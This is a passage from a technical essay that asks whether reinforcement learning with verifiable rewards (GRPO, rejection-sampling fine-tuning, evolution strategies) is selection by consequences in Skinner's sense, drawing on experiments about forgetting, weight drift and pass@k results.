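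DFT is an awkward case for defining selection by its equations. Applied to whole responses, it would have exactly the same average update as a selective process, even though the model produces no responses that could have consequences. Similarly, an expert could ignore MENACE's games and add beads for the best move in proportion to the number of those beads already in the box. DFT therefore counts as selection if selection is a pattern in the average change, but as instruction if selection requires behaviour to have consequences. Skinner's account includes that requirement, as do the tests of own variants and dependence.

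*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar equivalence by another route. It proves that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, which infers the rewards that would explain an expert's actions. A model trained on demonstrations therefore contains an implicit reward for every token. Li and colleagues extract these rewards and use them to train the model further with REINFORCE. This further training is selection because the rewards grade responses the model has sampled, although the standard comes from the demonstrations. During supervised fine-tuning, the reward is only a way of describing what the model has learned.

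### Filtered texts and their sources

The case for calling next-token training reinforcement is better when someone has filtered the texts. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that such training maximises a lower bound on the expected score when the reward is sparse. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out a derivation of this type. It begins by writing the expected score as an average over the responses of a reference policy, the source of the texts:

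J(θ) = E_ref[ (π_θ / π_ref) r ]

For any positive number u, u is at least 1 + log u. Applying this to the ratio of the two policies gives

J(θ) ≥ E_ref[ r (1 + log(π_θ / π_ref)) ]

On the right-hand side, training can change only the average of r log π_θ. When scores are 1 or 0, raising this average means raising the log-probability of the accepted responses, which is next-token training on a filtered set.

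If the base model is the reference policy for our prompt, the bound and the expected score both start at 0.12. After exact filtering, the expected score is 1, but the bound is only 0.12 × (1 + ln 8.33), or about 0.37. The bound becomes looser as the model moves away from the reference policy, as *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out. Qin and Springenberg tighten it by giving old samples more weight if they have become more probable under the current model.

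This bound holds no matter who wrote the texts, but the training passes the first two tests only if the texts are the model's own samples. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes the same distinction in its notation. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning is the case where every reward is +1 and the texts come from a fixed distribution that is independent of the model, whereas in STaR, ReST and ReST-EM the model generates the texts.

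### Correction by a teacher, token by token

On-policy distillation combines the model's own samples with a teacher's knowledge. The model being trained, called the student, writes a response. A second model, usually a stronger one, then reads it and calculates the probability that it would have given to each token at that point. Lin and colleagues show that the most widely used version amounts to rewarding each token by

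log( π_teacher / π_student )

Suppose a student has written "17 × 24 =" and each number is one token. The student samples 398, to which it gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave 0.01. The reward is ln(0.01 / 0.5), or about −3.9. If the student had sampled 408, to which it gave a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gave 0.9, the reward would have been ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about +2.2.

This version grades the token that the student produced without naming a better one, so it passes the evaluative test. But a program can also compare the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, and then raise the probability of 408 even when the student has written 398. This is instruction about the next token, given at a point that the student reached by itself. At any one position the two versions have the same average update, but the first can grade 408 only when the student produces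 it, while the second can raise its probability at any time. As with DFT, the equations for the average don't show this difference in how the student learns.

Even in the sampled version, the student is rewarded for agreeing with the teacher, and Lin and colleagues point out that the sign of the reward does not depend on whether the answer is correct. Training lowers the probability of a correct token if the student is more confident in it than the teacher is, and raises the probability of a wrong answer if the teacher favours it more strongly than the student does. If the student matched the teacher exactly, every reward would be zero. A better method of multiplication could not spread if the teacher seldom used it, whereas it could if a verifier gave the reward.

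Lin and colleagues therefore add a verifier. Their method keeps only the positive rewards in a correct response and only the negative ones in a wrong response. The verifier determines the direction of the change, and the teacher determines its size. In our example, a correct 408 would keep its reward of 2.2, but a token in a correct response would receive zero instead of a penalty if the teacher assigned it a lower probability than the student did.

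The table applies the five tests to these cases.

| Training | Own variants | Dependence | Evaluative feedback | Retention | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training on human text | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| DFT | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Imitating a teacher's filtered solutions | No | No | No | Only through the teacher's successes | Usually not |
| Imitating its own filtered samples, drawn afresh each round | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
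| On-policy distillation, every token compared | In part | In part | No | In part | Yes |
| On-policy distillation, sampled tokens only | Yes | Yes | Yes, for agreement with the teacher | Yes | Yes |

### GRPO and filtering on the same problems

If training a model to imitate its own successes is already selection, GRPO might add little. Chaudhry (2026) tested this in *Is It RL or Data?* by giving GRPO and RFT the same prompts and verifier. The problems came from a program that generates counting exercises. In a typical one, the model takes the integers from 3 to 51, keeps the even numbers and then the multiples of 8, squares them, reverses their digits and finds the median. Each answer is a single integer.

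Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights. One set of 100 prompts was easy for the base model, and another was mixed in difficulty. A third, "curated" set contained the 73 prompts from the mixed set that the base model had solved in one to seven of eight attempts, because a GRPO group is likely to contain both successes and failures on these prompts.

RFT sampled 192 responses to each prompt from the base model in a single round and trained on the correct ones. GRPO took 300 steps, each with eight responses to each of eight prompts, for a total of 19,200 responses. Chaudhry tried nine settings for RFT on each set of prompts but used a single published recipe for GRPO, so that poor tuning of RFT could not explain a win for GRPO. Each combination had three runs with different random seeds. The figures below are average percentage accuracy on 300 new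 problems when the model always takes its most probable next token. The base model scored 67.3.

| Method | Easy prompts | Mixed prompts | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 65.9 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| Iterated RFT, three rounds | – | – | 70.1 |
| GRPO | 74.3 | 78.8 | 77.8 |

GRPO beat RFT by 10.9 points on the curated prompts and led in all three pairs of runs. RFT had only 14,016 samples there, but GRPO also led by 8.4 points on the easy set and 9.2 on the mixed set, where both methods had 19,200 samples. Chaudhry specified the curated comparison before training and added the other two after seeing the test results.

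Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. After training on the mixed prompts, the GRPO model solved 58.0 per cent of the hard test problems. The base model solved 29.0 per cent, and the RFT models solved between 23.3 and 29.7 per cent. This fits how the two methods treat rare successes. RFT kept every correct sample, so only 595 of its 7,961 training examples on the mixed prompts came from hard problems. GRPO draws the same number of samples each time a prompt comes up, and gives a correct response a larger advantage when the other responses in its group are wrong.

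RFT scored 2.7 points lower on the curated prompts than on the mixed ones, although Chaudhry had predicted that choosing the prompts well would give it most of GRPO's advantage. Iterated RFT, which samples from the latest model in each of three rounds, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. This is some evidence that repetition matters, as expected from the test of repetition, though the iterated version also trained on more samples and took more steps. The 3.2 figure is also uncertain, because running the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

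The other 7.7 points have several possible causes. GRPO also learns from failures, compares responses within a group, draws new samples 300 times instead of three, and uses a higher learning rate. The experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

Two controls, each run once, changed only the reward. With GRPO on the mixed prompts and the same random seed, rewarding correct answers gave an accuracy of 78.7 per cent. Rewarding any response that finished within the length limit and stated an answer clearly, right or wrong, gave 63.7 per cent. A random reward gave 47.7 per cent, far below the base model, although random rewards have improved some other models. A random reward should leave only drift, so drift can evidently lower accuracy.

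The format reward shows how easy it is to misjudge what training has selected for. This reward never favoured a correct answer over a wrong one, yet it raised accuracy from 42.5 to 60.3 per cent when the model sampled its responses instead of taking the most probable tokens. RFT reached 51.2 to 54.4 per cent on the same measure, so its improvement might come entirely from learning to state an answer and stop. GRPO reached 70.1 to 77.1 per cent, which formatting alone doesn't seem to explain.

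With 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the base model solved 98.0 per cent at least once, and the GRPO models solved between 95.7 and 96.7 per cent. GRPO had made the model reliably solve problems that it previously solved only occasionally, but had not enlarged the set of problems it could solve. This test could detect little enlargement, because the base model left only two problems unsolved.

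GRPO's responses were also longer and more often hit the length limit, which counted as failure. Even if we count every cut-off RFT response as correct and every cut-off GRPO response as wrong, GRPO still leads by at least 6.0 points. On a separate set of harder problems, the limit cut off so many GRPO responses that Chaudhry draws no conclusion from that set. The comparison covers one artificial task and one base model, and its RFT recipe did not clearly improve on that model.

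### Is GRPO only filtered imitation?

Two earlier comparisons found a much smaller gap. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RAFT, which resembles RFT but draws new samples from the current model in every round. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) notes that one can regard such methods as REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, the model's average score on three sets of mathematics problems rose from 23.6 per cent to 52.3 with RAFT and 56.3 with GRPO. RAFT++, which adds GRPO's probability ratios and clipping but still ignores failures, reached 56.1.

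RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed down and GRPO overtook it after about 100 rounds. The entropy of the RAFT++ model had fallen quickly, so it was producing less varied responses for later rounds to learn from. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on failures helps preserve variety. They also found that some failures do harm. When every response in a group is wrong, plain REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 penalises them all, and removing those groups improved it considerably. GRPO ignores such groups automatically, and Xiong and colleagues attribute most of its advantage over REINFORCE to this.

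Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, make the theoretical case that GRPO is supervised training under another name. They start from the GRPO objective and simplify it in four steps:

1. Drop the penalty for moving away from the base model.
2. Assume that the probability ratios stay within the clipping range.
3. Use the fact that every token in a response has the same advantage.
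4. Separate the correct responses from the wrong ones, which leaves one weight for each group of responses.

The result is next-token training on the correct samples and its reverse on the wrong ones. Samineni and colleagues call this filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. They tested a version that weights successes and failures equally. Qwen3-8B scored 91.5 per cent on GSM8K with this version and 92.1 per cent with GRPO.

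The agreement depends on including the failures. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, Qwen-2.5-1.5B reached 71.4 per cent with GRPO, 65.9 with both successes and failures, and 53.6 with successes alone. The order reversed for the smaller 0.5B model, which reached 44.0 per cent with successes alone and 37.7 with GRPO, so the value of including failures varies even within one task.

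"Supervised" here describes only the form of the loss. The model, not a teacher, writes the responses, and a wrong response is never a target. Samineni and colleagues themselves attribute the method's value to sampling from the current policy and filtering by outcome. Even if their reduction is right, the training still passes all five tests.

The results are also compatible with Chaudhry's, because both earlier comparisons drew new samples throughout training, and Xiong and colleagues had about 860,000 problems available. Chaudhry's main version of RFT sampled once, from at most 100 prompts, and then trained on the same texts several times. Filtering comes close to GRPO when the model keeps producing new responses, at least on these mathematics problems. Chaudhry did not test a version of RFT that resampled at every step, so we don't know how much of the gap resampling would close.

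### What the model forgets

Training a model on its own samples also seems to affect its performance on tasks outside the training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated tasks. For each new task they trained dozens of models with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no penalty for moving away from the original model. GRPO improved the new skill and left the old ones almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar results on the new task only with some loss of old abilities, and in mathematics even small gains came with large losses.

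Shenfeld and colleagues could predict forgetting from the KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured only on the new task. A simple curve accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and for 96 per cent in a small experiment with handwritten digits. Their explanation is that a new task usually has many good solutions, and a model learning from its own samples tends to settle on one close to what it already does.

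Our prompt has this property, since any mixture of A and B answers correctly every time. If we average over the trained model's responses, the smallest KL divergence such a mixture can have from the base model is ln(1 / 0.12), or 2.12, which the 5:1 mixture produced by exact filtering achieves. A policy that always gives A has a divergence of 2.30, and one that always gives B has 3.91. The policy gradient ends between 2.12 and 2.30, near the minimum, whereas the divergence after next-token training depends on the demonstrations. Shenfeld and colleagues write their law as an average over the original model's responses instead, so these figures illustrate the argument but don't reproduce their measurements.

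REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 learns only from successes, yet it also stayed close to the original model. This suggests that GRPO forgets less mainly because the model generates the responses it trains on, not because GRPO also learns from failures.

The digit experiment shows that instruction can also limit forgetting. A small network had to say whether a digit was even or odd, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels were closest to what the network already tended to answer and used them as demonstrations. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, they trained a model on texts from a second model already trained with reinforcement learning, and the first model forgot no more than the second had. Retained abilities are therefore not enough to show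 that a model learned by selection, because a teacher who knew what the model already tended to do could have chosen demonstrations with the same effect.

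## Whether shared weights and gradients undermine the selection account

GRPO passes the five tests when we describe it in terms of responses, scores and probabilities. But a network has no separate entry for each response. All its responses depend on the same weights, which training adjusts together using gradients calculated by backpropagation. Someone could accept the account of changing probabilities and still deny that anything inside the model undergoes selection.

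### No copies and no lineages

In natural selection, successful variants leave copies of themselves. After a GRPO update, the program discards the responses and keeps only the weights, which contain no copy of any response. If selection requires copies, then GRPO isn't selection.

If GRPO isn't selection because the model keeps no copy of a sampled response, then operant learning isn't selection either, since a rat keeps no obvious copy of a lever press. The objection therefore can't show that the two processes differ. On Baum's looser standard of recurrence, a lasting disposition is enough, and the model's weights preserve a disposition between batches as the rat's nervous system does between presses.

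A stricter critic might ask for lineages, in which each variant descends from particular earlier ones. MENACE's beads have lineages, and filtering has them more loosely, since a model imitates a known file of accepted texts. In GRPO, thousands of responses have changed the same weights. If we reran the training without one of those responses, using the same random numbers, almost all later responses would probably differ slightly. Each response would therefore have thousands of ancestors, each with a tiny influence.

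This resembles blending inheritance, the old idea that offspring average the traits of their parents. Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin in 1867 that blending would soon swamp any rare variant. Blending is less of a problem for a language model because random sampling supplies new variants in every batch.

*Re-biologizing RL* (2025) recasts reinforcement learning in evolutionary terms and draws on Darwinian neurodynamics, the hypothesis that brains copy and select patterns of neural activity. If brains do this, operant learning might meet the stricter requirement after all, and GRPO would resemble it less. Skinner's claim doesn't depend on whether they do, because it concerns how often classes of behaviour occur.

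### Responses that nobody sampled

Selection makes a variant more or less common because of that variant's consequences. But a single GRPO update also changes the probabilities of countless responses that the program never sampled, including responses to prompts outside the batch. Those responses had no consequences, so the objection is that most of an update's effects must come from some process other than selection.

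Let X be the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" and Y the prompt "What is 23 × 19?". Suppose the model checks 2 per cent of its answers to each, so the odds of a check are 1 to 49. Suppose also that these odds depend on three weights, one that affects the odds on both prompts, one that affects only X and one that affects only Y.

We now train only on X, changing only these weights. Checks become more common in answers to X because every response with a check is correct and most of the others are wrong. The two weights that affect X receive the same gradient, so by the time the odds of a check on X have risen 49-fold, to 1:1, each weight has contributed a factor of 7. The shared weight has also multiplied the odds of a check on Y by 7, to 1:7. The model now checks 12.5 per cent of its answers to Y, although it never answered Y during training.

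The general rule follows from the policy gradient. After a small step on response y to prompt x, the log-probability of any response y′ to any prompt x′ changes by approximately

Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η Â ∇log π(y′ | x′) · ∇log π(y | x)

Here η is the learning rate and Â is the advantage of the sampled response. The product of the two gradients measures how much the two responses depend on the same weights in the same way. In our example, the product for a check on X and a check on Y is half the product for a check on X and itself. The product can also be negative, and then reinforcing one response makes the other less likely.

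Biologists call a similar effect a correlated response to selection. Farmers who bred dairy cows for milk yield also got less fertile cows, because some of the same genes affect both traits. An equation that Russell Lande published in 1979 predicts such changes from the genetic covariance between traits, which plays the same role as the product of gradients here. The farmers were still selecting for milk yield, even though their selection also changed fertility.

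Whether generalization counts as biased inheritance depends on what the variants are. If the variant is a general disposition to check, it succeeded on prompt X and persists in a form that also affects prompt Y. If the variants are responses to one particular prompt, the checks on Y inherit nothing, because no earlier response to Y was scored. Checks on Y then increase as a side effect of selection on X, and explaining the increase requires knowing which weights the two prompts share.

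Generalization can still help selection on Y begin sooner. The chance that a batch of eight responses to Y contains a check has risen from 0.15 to 0.66, so if Y enters the training set, the scores of those responses can soon reinforce or discourage checking there.

The spread is not always useful, as the experiment with Alice and Bob showed. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, measured the spread between more ordinary tasks by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on Countdown. In the middle of three runs, the KL divergence between the trained and original models was 0.38 on Countdown and between 0.01 and 0.05 on mathematics, chemistry and reading questions. When they then trained the model on chemistry, its behaviour on the reading questions changed by 0.04 in the middle run but by 4.43 in another. Hoy and colleagues did not count self-checks, so their results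 show that effects can spread between tasks but not how far self-checking spreads.

### Gradients as instruction

Backpropagation calculates a direction of change for every weight. This seems similar to a coach moving a player's arm into the right position. If specifying how a learner should change counts as instruction, then RLVR is instruction, whatever the verifier does.

The objection is right that backpropagation computes a direction for changing the weights, but that direction makes a response the model has already produced more likely. If the program samples A, the plain correct answer to our prompt, backpropagation computes a change that makes A more likely. It does the same for the wrong answer C if C is sampled, and REINFORCE doesn't apply that change only because C scores 0. If a faulty verifier accepted C and rejected A, the same calculation would make the model worse.

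So the training has two levels. Backpropagation computes the weight changes that make a given response more probable, but only trials reveal which responses succeed. The verifier provides very little information about which ones do. At a 12 per cent success rate, a verdict of correct or incorrect carries 0.53 bits on average, whereas a demonstration that singles out B, which has probability 0.02, carries 5.6 bits.

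Backpropagation can carry either instructive or evaluative feedback through a network. In the terms of Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges* (2019), it carries errors in next-token training and evaluations in RLVR.

Skinner's claim was about behaviour, and he did not say how nerve cells carry it out. That is our reply to the objection that we chose the level of behaviour because it gives the answer we wanted. It would be wrong to claim that RLVR selects among *weights*, because the program never tries out alternative values for them.

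### Evolution strategies

Another family of methods does try out alternative weights. Evolution strategies (ES) make random changes to a model and favour the changes that raise its score. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied ES to all the weights of models with up to eight billion of them. Each step works as follows:

1. Make 30 versions of the model by adding different random noise to its weights.
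2. Have each version answer the training questions, always taking its most probable next token.
3. Score the answers, and express each version's result as zᵢ, the number of standard deviations above or below the average.
4. Multiply each version's noise εᵢ by zᵢ, average the results, and add a fraction of this average to the original weights.
5. Discard the 30 versions and start again from the updated model.

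In symbols, the update is

θ ← θ + α (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ εᵢ

Evolution strategies (ES) uses no backpropagation. The versions of the model don't sample their tokens at random, so all the variation comes from their weights. On Countdown, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct's score rose from 10.0 per cent to 32.5 per cent with GRPO and to 60.5 per cent with ES. ES had a much smaller advantage with the newer model that Hoy and colleagues used, whose score rose from 20.5 per cent to 74.5 per cent with GRPO and to 75.1 per cent with 100 steps of ES.

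The smallest model Qiu and colleagues tested solved 0.1 per cent of the Countdown problems at first. GRPO raised this to 0.5 per cent at best, while ES raised it to 14.4 per cent. If the model's initial successes had been spread evenly over the problems, only about 3 per cent of GRPO's groups of 30 answers would have contained a correct one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that random changes to the weights can create a better model from which to continue searching.

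At first sight, the contrast with ES seems to support the objection about gradients, because ES searches for a direction that backpropagation simply calculates. But the average ES update is also a gradient. As Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, set out, before any rescaling of the scores it is the gradient of the smoothed objective

F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

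This is the average score of models made by adding random noise to θ, where σ sets the size of the noise. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that in very large models the ES update approaches the ordinary gradient if the noise is small enough. It also introduces EGGROLL, a faster version of ES that builds its noise from much smaller matrices. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) shows that EGGROLL's average update is a transformed gradient of the smoothed objective. Random trial can therefore follow a gradient on average, so a gradient alone does not make a process instruction rather than selection.

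Sarkar and colleagues also used ES for next-token prediction. They trained a small language model from scratch with populations of up to 1,048,576, using its predictions of existing text as the measure of fitness. This shows that the two levels can vary independently:

| Training | How it determines which behaviour to favour | How it finds the change in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token training with backpropagation | From the given text | By calculation |
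| Next-token training with ES | From the given text | By trial |
| GRPO | By trial | By calculation |
| ES with a verifier | By trial | By trial |

ES with a verifier passes the five tests, but it is closer to natural selection than to operant learning. Its variants are different versions of the whole model, and in Qiu and colleagues' procedure each version gives one fixed response to each prompt. GRPO is closer to operant learning because a single model varies its own behaviour, as Skinner's rat did.

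GRPO scores each response against others to the same prompt, whereas ES gives each version of the model one score for its responses to many prompts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses ES to reward agreement between a model's answer to a question and its separate statement about whether it knows the answer. The paper says standard training on individual examples can't optimize this agreement directly. However, a policy gradient could also optimize it by giving both responses a joint score.

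Most of the movement in ES is drift. Hoy and colleagues calculate that, in directions that don't affect the score, the squared distance from the starting weights grows as α²dT/N, where α is the learning rate, d the number of weights, T the number of steps and N the population size. Genetic drift also weakens as a population grows. With their settings (α = 0.00075, N = 30 and about four billion weights), the formula gives a distance of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. Training with GRPO on the same four tasks moved the weights by only 1.8.

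It is less clear whether this drift does harm. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that ES causes severe loss of earlier abilities. Hoy and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent over the four tasks with ES and rose to 78.3 with GRPO. Ba and colleagues, however, found that other abilities mostly survived and that a small share of larger weight changes produced the gains on the trained task. They attribute the earlier reports of forgetting to overfitting.

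ES also seems to preserve more ways of reaching a correct answer. When Ba and colleagues trained models on GSM8K, the GRPO models did worse than their base models on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons, whereas ES raised both measures on average. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, ES typically caught up with reinforcement learning at two attempts and did better with more. They argue that ES favours regions of weights where nearby models also do well. Scoring only the most probable response may also contribute, because there is little gain in making that response still more probable.

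### Breeding dogs and training them

The blog post *Models Don't “Get Reward”* compares reinforcement learning to breeding dogs. A breeder asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds the ones that do, kills the others, and repeats this with each generation until the dogs sit on command, without any dog ever getting a biscuit. Similarly, the post argues, a training program uses reward to change a model's weights, but the model never receives the reward, so we shouldn't assume that it wants any.

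A reader of the post objected that this describes genetic algorithms better than gradient-based training. A breeder doesn't need to know how a dog's brain produces sitting, whereas a gradient calculation uses the relation between each weight and the behaviour. The reader instead compared gradient-based training to observing one dog's brain and then altering it to make sitting more likely.

This correction is good at the level of weights. Breeding fits evolution strategies (ES) better, but still imperfectly. When the learning rate α is half the noise scale σ, a version that scores two standard deviations above the average passes on a thirtieth of its noise, and the update subtracts some of the noise of versions that score below average. The update therefore combines small contributions from many versions, whereas a puppy inherits from only two parents and never inherits the opposite of a dog's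 traits.

GRPO is more like ordinary dog training than the post suggests. When a trainer gives a dog a biscuit for sitting, the taste changes the dog's brain in ways that make sitting more likely. The brain doesn't receive the biscuit itself, just as the network doesn't receive its score. Skinner already counted this as selection by consequences, so the post is wrong to treat biscuits and selection as alternatives.

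The post is more convincing when it separates behaviour that past reward made common from behaviour that aims at future reward. The experiments with devalued food suggest that rats can do both. The mechanics of GRPO show that a model can learn without pursuing a score, but they don't rule out that some trained models pursue one.

The post also discusses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When researchers moved the coin to the left, the agent still went right. According to the post, this is less puzzling if reward selects behaviour, because the training favoured "go to the coin" and "go right" equally. But we would expect the same result from training an animal with food. If the lit lever is always the left one, food reinforces both pressing the lit lever and pressing the left lever.

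### Variation that isn't blind

For variation to be blind, Campbell required that a correct trial be no more likely than an incorrect one. Pretraining makes good responses much more likely than chance, and a model that reasons as it writes can correct a mistake before giving its answer. RLVR therefore does not count as selection if selection requires blind variation.

"Blind" can mean that nothing guides the trials, or only that nobody yet knows which trial will succeed. Barto requires only the second. He writes that reinforcement learning can generate alternatives in a very sophisticated way, as long as the outcome of a trial is not completely known beforehand, because otherwise there is nothing left to discover.

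GRPO has this requirement built in, because a group of responses that are all correct does not change the weights. The stored answer, 408, violates the requirement only when the model uses it to write the response, as in STaR's rationalization step.

We can also estimate how much of the search happened during pretraining. A random three-digit number has a 1/900 chance of being the right answer to 17 × 24. The base model answers correctly with probability 0.12, which is 108 times as high, and perfect selection could raise that by a further factor of 8.3. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining has covered 69 per cent of the distance from a random guess to certainty. If we measured from random strings of tokens instead, pretraining's share would be far larger.

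Campbell could accept guided trials by tracing their guidance to earlier blind variation and selection. This defence doesn't work well here, because the guidance comes mostly from next-token training, which is instruction rather than selection. Anyone who insists on Campbell's condition should therefore reject the selectionist reading of both RLVR and plant breeding.

A response still needs an outside test even when the model reasons within it. If a model writes 410, checks it and changes it to 408, the error has guided the correction, which violates Campbell's condition. But the verifier scores the whole response, including the check, so training still tests whether responses with such corrections succeed more often than others.

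Random changes to weights show most clearly how much the starting point matters. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5 models and found that a larger share of the changes improved performance in larger models. They then generated up to 5,000 altered versions of a model in a single round, kept the best (often 50), and combined their answers by vote. This mostly matched or beat GRPO and ES with the same training computation, though part of the gain came from better formatting, and each answer took many times more computation to produce.

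The same effect appeared in a small network that learned to continue curves. Before any pretraining, none of 1,000 random changes gave a useful prediction for a test line. After pretraining on several kinds of curve, some changes predicted the line well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, so random changes could not improve it. The changes were made without regard to their effects in all three cases, but only in the second did they include improvements that could be selected.

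A single round of guessing also rewards changes that score well by luck. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar search on GSM8K with 18 models, which sampled 300 random changes and kept the 20 that scored highest. On new questions, some of the 20 changes still helped in 12 of the models, but on average only 20 per cent of the changes did. ES and GRPO correct for luck to some extent, because each new round retests what the last one favoured.

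## Whether selection creates reasoning ability or only makes it more frequent

Pretraining supplies most of the variation that RLVR selects from, so RLVR may only make existing ways of reasoning more common. Philosophers of biology have had much the same argument about natural selection. Some hold that selection explains how common a trait is but never where it came from, while others hold that it can explain both.

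### Sober's classroom and Neander's reply

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober imagined a classroom that admits only children who read at a certain level. The rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why any particular child does, since that depends on how the child learned to read. Sober held that natural selection likewise explains the makeup of a population, but not why an individual organism has its traits.

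Karen Neander replied in 1988 that this overlooks cumulative selection. When selection makes a useful variant common, more individuals carry it, so the next useful mutation is more likely to occur in one of them. An eye needs many such steps and would almost certainly never have arisen if selection had not spread the earlier ones. On Neander's view, selection therefore helps explain the origin of complex traits as well as their frequency. Sober was not persuaded, and the two continued to argue about it in the 1990s.

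Sober's point holds for a single batch of responses. The verifier scores a response only after the model has finished writing it, so the score can't explain why that response contains a self-check. But an RLVR update changes the policy that writes the next batch, whereas turning a child away from the classroom doesn't change how well the next applicant reads. On the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", exact filtering raised the probability of a correct answer with a check from 0.02 to 0.167. The scores of earlier responses therefore help explain why a later response contains a check.

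An invented example shows what Neander's point would mean for a language model. Suppose a problem takes four steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1. It then solves the problem with probability 0.0001, and only 0.08 per cent of batches of eight attempts contain a success. Now suppose RLVR on easier, one-step problems raises the probability of each step to 0.9. The model then solves the four-step problem with probability 0.66, often enough for RLVR to reinforce complete solutions, even though none has earned a reward before.

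Whether this counts as creating an ability depends on how many attempts we allow. The original model would have had a 2.5 per cent chance of solving the four-step problem in 256 attempts, but would almost certainly have solved it in 100,000. No number of attempts is a natural cutoff. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash*, a language model normally gives every finite text some probability above zero. If a probability above zero were enough for an ability, an untrained network could already prove every theorem that has a proof.

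The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the debate about RLVR as a choice between "genuine reasoning improvement" and "optimized selection". If Neander is right, both could be true, because selection in small steps could itself produce a genuine improvement. Experiments are needed to find out whether RLVR does this in practice.

### Problems solved in many attempts

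Most of the experiments use pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, with large k. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of solving it at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose training raises p from 0.3 to 0.9 on one problem and lowers it from 0.02 to zero on another. Average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 per cent, and average pass@256 falls from 99.7 to 50 per cent. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives limits on how many times the pass@k curves of a base model and its trained version can cross.

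Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossings in many open models. For mathematics, they compared LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights to versions of the same models trained by GRPO, on problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to AIME 2024. They also tested models on programming and on mathematical questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when k, the number of attempts, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Chaudhry's GRPO models also solved slightly fewer problems in 64 attempts than their base model did.

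Yue and colleagues also tracked a model during training. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 fell steadily. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, and sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of eight helped only slightly. In the table of responses, a penalty for moving away from the base model (a KL penalty) protects rarer correct answers. In these experiments, however, a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, so the table does not reliably predict what this penalty does in a real network.

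The same study also compared the texts by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. The trained model's solutions to two AIME problems had low perplexity under the base model, and Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model could already produce them. Two problems are a small sample, though, and a solution with low perplexity can still be very unlikely. A 1,000-token response with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹. The measurement shows that the trained model writes in a way typical of the base model, but not how often the base model would reach the same solution.

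Learning from a teacher had a different effect. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, stayed well above its base model as k increased. We would expect this from instruction, which can supply a response that the learner almost never produces.

### Correct answers from incorrect reasoning

Pass@k with a large k also counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 12 per cent of the problems in 128 attempts and 64 per cent in 1,024. A model's wrong answers aren't spread so evenly, but some of its successes at large k may still be lucky guesses.

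To check whether correct answers were just guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them for the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing therefore can't explain all of the base models' success, but the AIME check covers very few problems.

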